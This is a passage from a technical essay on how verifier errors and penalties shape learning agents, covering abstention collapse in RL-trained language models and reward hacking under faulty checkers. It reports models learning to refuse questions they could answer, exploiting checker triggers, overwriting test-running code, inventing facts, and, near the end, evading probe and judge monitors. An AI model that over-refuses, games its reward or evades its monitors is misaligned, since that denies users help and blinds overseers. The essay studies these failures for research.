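Kaplow gives examples from several areas of law. A company may avoid a promotional discount because it could look like an attempt to drive out a rival. The risk of a mistaken securities suit can raise the cost of capital even for a company that has misrepresented nothing. Fear of malpractice suits may lead doctors to refuse high-risk patients or stay out of certain fields, much as the informed agent abstains on hard problems. Firms may also avoid efficient contracts if a court could misjudge their performance.

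The empirical evidence is much weaker than the theory. Kaplow cites studies of litigation over share offerings, of doctors who avoid risky procedures and patients, and of malpractice law and the supply of doctors, but calls this evidence only suggestive. A doctor who gives up a procedure may fear deserved suits as well as wrongful ones. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts err about the standard of care or how their errors affect behaviour, and that the theory had so far produced no useful predictions.

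Tax audits give better data on people who leave a programme after a check. The Earned Income Tax Credit is an American wage subsidy that low-income workers claim on their tax returns. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) used random audits from 2006 to 2009 and found that audited claimants became more than 6 percentage points less likely to claim the credit within four years. Because the tax authority chose these people at random, the audits very probably caused the drop.

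Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, studied the far more common audits by post, which target suspicious returns. They compared audited and unaudited people with similar risk scores, where chance partly determined who was audited. Over several years, audited people were less likely to claim the credit or to file a tax return at all. Many had lost the credit because they did not reply or sent too little evidence. Earlier studies by the National Taxpayer Advocate, which Guyton and colleagues cite, indicate that many people audited this way don't realise it or don't understand which documents to send. Some people therefore probably lost money they were entitled to, which is a wrongful penalty.

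The drop in claims is still not a reliable measure of overdeterrence. By an earlier official estimate, 43% to 50% of claimants had claimed too much, and the sample came from the riskiest 6% of claims. Some of those who stopped claiming were presumably ineligible, so the audit correctly deterred them. Guyton and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these people from eligible people who were confused or put off. Both audit studies also measure behaviour after an audit, whereas the participation model concerns people who anticipate a penalty.

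A direct test would vary w, hold m and s fixed, and let participants leave. Rizzolli and Stanca's theft experiment varied w, but participants could only steal or refrain, so it can't show how many honest people would have paid to avoid the game.

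## Why learning agents become more cautious than the penalties warrant

An agent that knows a verifier's error rates avoids an activity only when the expected penalties outweigh the expected benefits. Most agents start without that knowledge and learn from the penalties they happen to receive, which can lead them to give up activities that are worth the risk. An agent that avoids whatever it has been penalised for may never find out that the penalty was bad luck. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers can also make a model refuse nearly every question, including those it answers well.

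### Bad luck that never gets corrected

Suppose an action earns +1 nine times in ten and a wrongful penalty of −5 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so an agent that knows the odds takes it every time. A learner that doesn't know them might keep a running average of its results and quit for good once the average turns negative. A single penalty in the first five tries is enough, since at most four gains came before it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Later penalties make some of the remaining learners quit too, bringing the total to 56%.

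For a wrongful penalty of any whole number L, the chance that such a learner eventually quits is wL / (1 − w), provided the action is worth taking on average. With w = 0.1, this gives:

| Penalty L | Average value of the action | Learners that eventually quit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 11% |
| 3 | +0.6 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.4 | 56% |
| 8 | +0.1 | 89% |

An informed agent would take the action in every row.

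A learner that quits after an unlucky start never sees the results that would have corrected its estimate, whereas one with a lucky start continues and learns the true average. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect, which *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) traces to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March.

A learner can underestimate an option even if it never stops trying it. Denrell proves that a learner's average is, on average, too low whenever it takes more samples after good results than after bad ones. In one example, the payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while a first average of −1 shrinks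 only to about −0.67. Across many such learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% are negative. More variable payoffs increase the bias, so rare, heavy penalties bias the learner more than frequent, light ones with the same average. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough.

Better statistics don't remove the problem entirely. A Bayesian learner, which weights small samples correctly, is right on average across all the cases it might face. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates below the correct average, and a few learners with high estimates offset them. Denrell cites good experimental support for the hot stove effect in people, and field data on risk-taking by executives.

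### Whether language models learn this way

Unlike the learner in the example, training methods such as GRPO sample a fixed number of responses to each prompt, and an average over a fixed number of tries is unbiased. If the learner made eight tries before judging the action, it would see a negative average 19% of the time. With 64 tries, that would fall to 5%. GRPO also makes small updates and then samples again, so one wrongful penalty seldom removes a behaviour permanently.

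But even when the number of responses is fixed, the number that contain a particular action can vary. If penalties have lowered the probability of a useful action to 1%, a group of 64 responses contains no example of it 53% of the time, and such a group can't correct the earlier penalties. The conditions for the hot stove effect therefore return once an action has become rare. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect in language model training, so this remains a prediction.

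Within a single session, small models can become more likely to repeat an action that has failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models as agents and found that adding a failed tool call and its error message to the transcript made all six more likely to write exactly the same call again. The average increase was 17.38 nats, a factor of about 35 million, from a starting probability near zero. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure.

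Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the result. In a code-repair task, an error report made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but their tendency to copy it was much stronger. These failures were real and the models were small, so larger agents may respond differently to a wrongful penalty.

### How training can silence a model

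A model can also become too cautious without any bad luck. When a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, an agent that knows its chance of being right follows Chow's rule: it answers only when that chance is above a threshold set by L. Che and colleagues prove that a model trained on the same scores can drift towards refusing every question, even with a perfect verifier.

Suppose L is 4, so Chow's threshold is 80%. Four-fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model gets 25% of them right. The rest are easy, and it gets 95% of them right. Its average score is 0.25 − 4 × 0.75 = −2.75 for answering a hard question and 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = +0.75 for answering an easy one.

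| Behaviour | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.05 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

The last policy is the best, but training may not reach it. Refusing every question achieves nearly all the available improvement and is easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to tell the questions apart.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Training changes v at the rate

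p(1 − p) × [score − β(v − v₀)]

where "score" is the average score for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms in the brackets. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. As answers disappear, so does the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model.

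If the decision to answer were separate for each question, this wouldn't matter much. The log-odds of answering would settle at v₀ + score/β, where the brackets equal zero. For a small β, this value is far above zero for easy questions and far below zero for hard ones, so the agent would nearly always answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones, in line with Chow's rule.

But a language model uses the same parameters to decide about all questions. In the extreme case where all questions share one value of v, only the average score of −2.05 matters, and the model stops answering the easy questions along with the hard ones. Suppose the model starts by answering 88% of questions and β is 0.001. By the time it answers only 0.1%, the KL term in the brackets is about +0.009, far too small to offset −2.05. The KL penalty can't rule out total refusal in advance either, because the penalty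 for total refusal is finite. Here it is about 0.002 points per question, while the model gains 1.80 points per question by no longer answering.

A real model has some signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. Che and colleagues assume that this signal has a limited range, such as 0 to 1 for a confidence score. The model can start answering easy questions again by learning to give the signal more weight, but the weight grows very slowly while it rarely answers. The time this takes rises exponentially with the weight required.

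In the models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below Chow's threshold, L/(1 + L).
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
- All questions share parameters, and the signal that tells them apart has a limited range.

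### A reward curve that looks like progress

With one shared decision, the formula for v also gives the speed of the collapse. Let D be the average loss from answering, which is 2.05 in the example. Once the probability of answering, p, is small, it falls roughly as 1/(Dt), where t is training time. The average reward is −D × p, or about −1/t. At t = 100, the model answers about 0.5% of questions and the average reward is about −0.01. At t = 1,000, it answers about 0.05% and the average reward is about −0.001.

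Che and colleagues prove that, until the model starts to escape, the same law holds up to logarithmic factors when the model has a signal of limited range. In their simulations, changing β by a factor of 100 hardly affected the curve.

A developer who watches only the average reward would see it rise smoothly from −1.80 towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, as in a successful run. The reward rises because the model has stopped losing points on hard questions. It has also stopped earning points on easy ones, but this barely lowers the average because they contributed only 0.15 points. The warning sign is a fall in the share of questions answered, especially among those the starting model got right.

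### When every penalty becomes a penalty of 1

GRPO also distorts learning because the size of a penalty has no effect on the advantages when a group contains only two different rewards. This happens even under a rule with three outcomes once answers are rare. In a group of 64 responses with one answer and 63 abstentions, a right answer gets an advantage of +7.9 and a wrong one gets −7.9, whether the penalty is 1, 4 or 9.

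When answers are this rare, training encourages answering any question the model gets right more than half the time. With L = 4, the designer wanted the model to answer only questions it gets right more than 80% of the time. For questions it gets right 50% to 80% of the time, training encourages answering while answers are rare and discourages it once they are common. The answer rate on these questions then tends to settle near one answer per group, so it depends on the group size rather than on the penalty. The same model can therefore be too cautious on easy questions and too bold on moderately hard ones.

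Che and colleagues checked this on features taken from a real language model, training only the few parameters that decide whether to answer. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. Penalty size began to matter at an answer rate of about one per group, as predicted, and this threshold moved when the group size changed. Dr. GRPO keeps the size of the penalty but does not prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response gets the same reward and sampling new ones does not prevent it either. This makes the collapse faster per training step but does not change its speed per response generated.

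### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. Its first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

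The researchers then tracked the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right.

A paired control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions had stopped the agent from answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty on a fixed set of questions were essentially zero, as expected from the shared factor.

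A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although that model had been more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps before rising again, so a developer who stopped training at 5,000 steps would not have seen the recovery. By the end, the median probability of answering the easy questions was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65 because the model was still unlikely to answer many of them.

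The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and both models come from the same family. The forced choice at the first token is also more clear-cut than ordinary refusal, which can come at any point in a response. Whether free-form refusals collapse in the same way remains untested.

The first condition may be common, at least for hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark with a penalty of only 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Newer models may do better, and developers can train on easier questions than those in the benchmark.

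### What wrongful penalties add

The collapse can happen without verifier errors, but wrongful penalties make the first condition easier to meet. The noisy threshold for a single answer also applies to average accuracy across a training set, so an agent that answers everything loses points on average when its average accuracy is below that threshold. With L = 4, w = 0.1 and m = 0, a training set is at risk when average accuracy is below 89%, compared with 80% without wrongful penalties.

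Suppose the model gets 95% right on two-thirds of the questions and 65% right on the rest, for an average of 85%. With an accurate verifier, answering everything earns an average of +0.25 per question, so the first condition fails and there is no collapse. With w = 0.1, answering still earns +0.275 per question on the more reliable group but loses 1.075 per question on the rest, for an overall average of −0.175. The first condition now holds, and training can lead the model to stop answering all the questions, including the two-thirds that an informed agent would still answer.

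Once w exceeds 20%, every training set meets the condition. But an informed agent would then refuse everything too, so refusing everything would no longer be excess caution.

Under this rule, a wrongful penalty turns a score of +1 into −L, so each additional percentage point of answers wrongly rejected lowers the average score by (1 + L)/100. Che and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by having 3,600 graded answers judged again by hand. Their string-matching checker had wrongly rejected 5% to 13% of all answers to the hard questions, mostly because it missed alternative names or answers written as full sentences. The model's true accuracy on those questions was 30% to 35%, compared with a measured 23%, so the checker had rejected between a quarter and a third of the correct answers. After correction, average accuracy over the whole mix was still about 46%, against a threshold of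 82%, so the condition would have held without the wrongful penalties, although they deepened the average loss in these experiments.

### When penalties teach useful restraint

The same scoring rule has also worked well. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call it Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They first tested it on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They used Dr. GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties.

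Without a penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

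This pattern fits the collapse theory. The model trained without penalties reached 84% accuracy, which is above the thresholds for penalties of 1, 2 and 5 (50%, 67% and 83%) but below those for 10 and 20 (91% and 95%). With a penalty of 10, the model collapsed and then escaped. With a penalty of 20, it collapsed and had not escaped when the run ended. The match is only suggestive, because the models were less accurate early in training and also lost points for badly formatted or overlong responses. These runs also had no KL penalty pulling the model towards its starting point, so the collapses could not have involved losing that pull.

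Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH. The last column uses a penalty of 10 for all five models.

| Training penalty | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.30 |
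| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. With a penalty of 10, the model lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is still worthwhile where a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a well-informed agent would have kept more of the right answers.

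Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the model without a penalty usually solved and the model trained with a penalty of 10 usually refused. On three of them, the penalized model was clearly too cautious. It abstained on 69% to 78% of attempts, although the model without a penalty had been right at least 98% of the time, well above the 91% threshold for answering under Chow's rule. On the other two, the model without a penalty had been right about 86% and 88% of the time, so Chow's rule also recommends abstaining.

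The MATH results also include some wrongful penalties. Answers that differed from the key only in notation made up 10% of the answers marked wrong for the model trained without a penalty, and 21% for the model trained with a penalty of 5. They were about 1% of all responses for both models, but their share of rejections was higher for the second because it made fewer real mistakes. Wrongful penalties were therefore rare enough to leave the incentives mostly intact.

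Stating a penalty has much less effect than training on it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained on GSM8K and never did on a set of medical questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate did rise, from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. These models are now old, but the contrast shows that a scoring rule that makes models too cautious when they are trained on it can leave them not cautious enough when it is only given as an instruction.

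A model should also abstain when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model earned a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On the main test set, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% for the original model. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while needless abstention rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Much of this gain came from supervised training on worked examples, which preceded the reinforcement learning.

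### Penalising needless abstention

Liang and colleagues kept needless abstention low by taking away a point whenever the model said "I don't know" to an answerable question. They also trained versions with half that penalty and with none.

| Penalty for needless abstention | Right, answerable questions | Needless abstention | Declined, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
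| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The full penalty removed nearly half the needless abstentions and raised accuracy by 11 points, but it also led the model to decline fewer unanswerable questions. The method requires someone to label every training question as answerable or not.

Under this scoring, a model does not learn to admit that an answerable question is too hard for it. A wrong answer to such a question scored 0 and an abstention −1, so a model that recognised the question as answerable would always do better to guess.

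Penalising abstention as well as wrong answers can also defeat the purpose of the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty for each abstention is k, the agent should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (L − k)/(1 + L). Average accuracy must also exceed this threshold to avoid the first condition for collapse. In the example with 80% hard questions, average accuracy is 39%, so k would have to be more than 2.05. The model should then answer anything it is more than 39% likely to get right, although the penalty for wrong answers was meant to ensure that it answered only when at least 80% likely to be right.

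Changing the training questions avoids this conflict. In the same example, answering everything stops losing points once easy questions make up at least 79% of the set, or 91% with w = 0.1. Another option is to measure the KL penalty in the opposite direction. Che and colleagues show that the penalty then grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero, which keeps the rate above a floor proportional to β.

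### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence r, from 0 to 1. The designer waits until deployment to decide which answers to withhold, and withholds those with r below L/(1 + L). If mistakes later become more or less harmful, the designer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

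The model reports a probability r that its answer is right, and training scores this report as 1 − (Y − r)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, so the expected score is highest when r is the true probability of being right. Because the model always gives a report, it can't lose its training signal by ceasing to answer.

The Brier score alone would give the model a reason to answer badly. A model that is right with probability q and reports q honestly scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average. This is 0.79 at q = 0.3 and 0.91 at q = 0.1, so the model could gain by getting more answers wrong and reporting lower confidence to match. An extra reward of more than 1 for each right answer removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues used 2.

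Coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80% on the mix of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering. Accuracy and calibration also improved. Coverage ended at 98% in a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

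Wrongful penalties also distort the model's reported confidence, but this is easy to correct if the errors are random and the designer knows their rates. A model trained on noisy verdicts learns to report the chance that the verifier will accept its answer, m + Jc, where c is the chance that the answer is right. With w = 0.1 and m = 0, the model reports 0.765 for an answer that is 85% likely to be right, so the answer falls below a threshold of 0.8. Subtracting m and dividing by J gives back 0.85, which is above the threshold. This correction doesn't work for systematic errors, because the model may learn to report low confidence on the kinds of correct answer that the verifier tends to reject.

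Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to read its internal state at each token and estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. Generation stops when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3, an older small model, got 16% right when it answered everything. When the threshold was set so that it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. A Qwen2.5 model got 43% right when it answered everything. At the same abstention rate, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the baseline methods.

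Confidence reports do not always beat direct training, however. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model on MATH to state its confidence in words, then applied the threshold for each penalty. It did about as well as direct training with Reinforced Hesitation when the penalty for a mistake was 0 or 1, but worse at higher penalties. With a penalty of 10, it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, compared with 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong for direct training. Many of its correct answers came with stated confidence below the 91% threshold. But the MATH questions were mostly ones the model could solve, so direct training carried little risk of collapse. That risk is much higher on a training set dominated by questions the model gets wrong.

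## When the agent can learn which errors pay

Random errors mostly just slow training, as long as J is positive. Systematic errors can do more than slow training, because training changes how often responses contain the feature that causes the error. The error rate can therefore climb towards 100% during training if the error increases the agent's reward, or fall to zero if it doesn't.

### Errors that spread and errors that fade

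Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly and begins 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones with a certain word. If a verifier passes every response that begins with that word and judges the rest accurately, m = 10%. If it instead rejects every response that begins with the word, w = 10%. J = 0.9 in both cases.

| Verdict on responses with the word | Average reward with the word | Average reward without it | Effect of training | J |
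|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 1 | 0.2 | The word spreads | Falls from 0.9 towards 0 |
| Always fail | 0 | 0.2 | The word fades | Rises from 0.9 towards 1 |

If the errors were random, J would stay at 0.9 throughout. Here, training makes missed violations more common because they earn reward, and wrongful penalties rarer because they reduce reward.

Once every response contains the word that guarantees a pass, all rewards are equal and learning stops. The model's final accuracy depends on how much it learned before then and on whether using the word makes its answers better or worse.

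### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the model's true accuracy could still be tracked when errors were planted in the checker that set the rewards. The experiments trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 64 questions with four responses each. The difficulty was chosen so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate checker.

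The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, m = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, w = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the symbol | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
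| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort these results into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. They classify the effects of random errors and systematic wrongful penalties as delays. The label fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

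In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean result. The checker that accepts answers within 10% passes anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the right answer is 79.637. In runs with tolerant checkers like this one, m rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every response passed and the models had little left to learn from. The plateau scores may also overstate what the models learned, because untrained Qwen scores 53.3% just by sampling its tokens less randomly.

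In a collapse, accuracy falls, in this case almost to zero. The model rewarded for "python" began to write programs for the sums and, since it couldn't run them, made up the output. In one response it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. The models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, although the larger model trained for only 250 steps.

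### Conditional advantage

A trigger is the feature that sets off a systematic error. "Certainly" and "python" are both triggers for missed violations, but they brought different ways of answering with them. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* measures this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an accurate verifier:

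C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

S_t is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage of response y under accurate verdicts. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the accurate advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has C = (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or +0.33, while a trigger that appears only in a wrong answer has C = −1. A positive C means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

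To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a checker that passed any response containing one of the phrases. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses at the start | Final accuracy |
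|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, when the checker rewarded "reason step by", the model repeated the instructions from its prompt and never answered. If such phrases were rare at the start, they usually faded and did no harm. The model rewarded for "let me verify", for instance, ended up about as accurate as it would have been with a perfect checker.

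The starting frequency probably matters because it determines how often the checker gives the faulty verdict. With four responses per question, a phrase found in 5.9% of responses appears in about 22% of groups, and one found in 12.8% appears in about 42%, assuming it is spread evenly over the questions. In the other groups the checker is accurate, and training there discourages habits that accompany wrong answers. A harmful phrase that starts out rare can therefore disappear before the faulty verdicts reinforce it much.

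Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the four phrases don't fit that rule. The product increases across "let me verify", "add the first" and "to the result", in that order, while final accuracy falls from 89% to 72% to 68%. The frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage have to be considered separately.

The error rate at the start of training is a worse guide. In one comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers up to the same distance above or below the right answer, and another accepted the same range on one side only. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that accepting errors on only one side pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate. The starting rate also depends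 on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

To compute the conditional advantage, a developer needs trustworthy verdicts on a sample of responses. With such verdicts for every response, the developer wouldn't need the faulty verifier. A few hundred hand-checked responses might be enough to screen for a suspected trigger, but the developer has to suspect it first. The experiment also covered only phrases that appeared in at least 5% of responses, so it doesn't show what happens with a trigger that initially appears in 0.1% of them.

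Some triggers are also hard to produce on purpose. When the checker passed any response within a certain length range, m mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges close to the length the model's answers reached anyway.

### Learning to avoid a wrongful penalty

Systematic wrongful penalties do less damage to accuracy, but they still change behaviour. In the most extreme test in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, the checker rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Both models wrote almost entirely in English at first, so w began near 100%. It dropped quickly as Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo distorted its English until the program no longer recognised it. Both models then received useful rewards and their accuracy rose, but later than it would have with an accurate checker.

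This change does little harm to final accuracy, so an accuracy curve wouldn't show it, but it would matter to a developer who wanted a model that answers English speakers in English. A text-comparison checker that rejects "0.5" has a similar but smaller effect. It teaches the model to write fractions, which is a problem if any later user prefers decimals.

A model can learn to avoid a wrongful penalty only if the checker accepts some alternative answer. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, no response earns a reward and the model learns nothing in that subject.

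Two planted errors can also interact. The researchers combined the rule that rejects English with the rule that passes anything containing "Certainly", and gave the rejection precedence when both applied. The wrongful penalty protected Qwen by pushing it into Chinese, where "Certainly" hardly occurs, so training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although the "Certainly" rule alone had caused only a plateau.

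### Penalties for detected cheating

Developers can also penalise an agent when a monitor detects reward hacking, which means obtaining reward without doing what the designer intended. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three training environments in which the open model Qwen3-4B learns to hack without being prompted to.

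- In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems. It earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can overwrite the function that runs the tests.
- In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions and earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer. It also earns half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own mistaken suggestion.
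- In the biography environment, the reward gives double weight to detail, and the model learns to invent facts.

The researchers trained with GRPO and ran every setting ten times with different random seeds. Most of the analysis concerns the coding environment, where they compared two kinds of real monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, which read the responses. They also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%.

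With a penalty from either real monitor, the model still learned to hack in most runs. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned about programming at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. Models trained against the real monitors learned to avoid detection, which is impossible when errors are random. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so adding a second judge may give less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

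For the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues calculate that hacking earns an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. This assumes the model solves about 35% of the problems, as it does when hacking usually starts to rise sharply. A penalty of 3 reproduces these figures, and the same calculation works for the other monitors. Before training, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of acceptable responses.

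| Monitor | J | Hacking earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80 | 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.40 | 3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.40 | 1.55 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65 |
| Probe, before training | 0.41 | 3.5 − 0.51 × 3 = 1.97 | 1.55 − 0.096 × 3 = 1.26 |

This is the compliance condition b ≤ Js in another form. The gain from hacking is b = 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95. The effective penalty Js is 2.4 with the 90% monitor, which is enough to deter hacking, but only about 1.2 with the other two. At this penalty, hacking therefore had the higher expected reward under the probe from the start, without the agent having to learn to evade it.

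The 70% monitor is the more informative comparison because its J was almost identical to the probe's. Hacking also brought a net gain in reward against this monitor, yet it did at least as well as the probe. The 90% monitor had twice the probe's J, so its success is weaker evidence about the effect of error patterns. These results suggest that patternless errors can help more than extra accuracy measured before training.

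Accuracy measured before training was also a poor guide to a judge's accuracy during training. Four judges scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Models trained against the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

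### Strong and frequent penalties

If a penalty is too weak, the agent still gains reward by hacking, and if it is too strong, training mainly optimises the monitor's verdict. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the average of the other rewards. They varied this ratio by changing the size of the penalty, lowering the score at which the monitor raised a flag, and making the penalty proportional to the monitor's score.

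Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking. As penalties made up more of the reward, hacking became less common (a correlation of −0.65), but models trained against probes also showed more learned avoidance. The link with avoidance was much weaker (a correlation of magnitude 0.24), so penalty strength explains little of the variation in avoidance between runs. At the heaviest setting, a proportional penalty with twice the usual weight, the model degenerated in 40% of runs and gave only wrong answers.

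A gentler option is screening, in which the developer drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Screening stopped the models from changing their internal activations to avoid the probe, though some still learned to hack. It did not help when judges were used instead of a probe.

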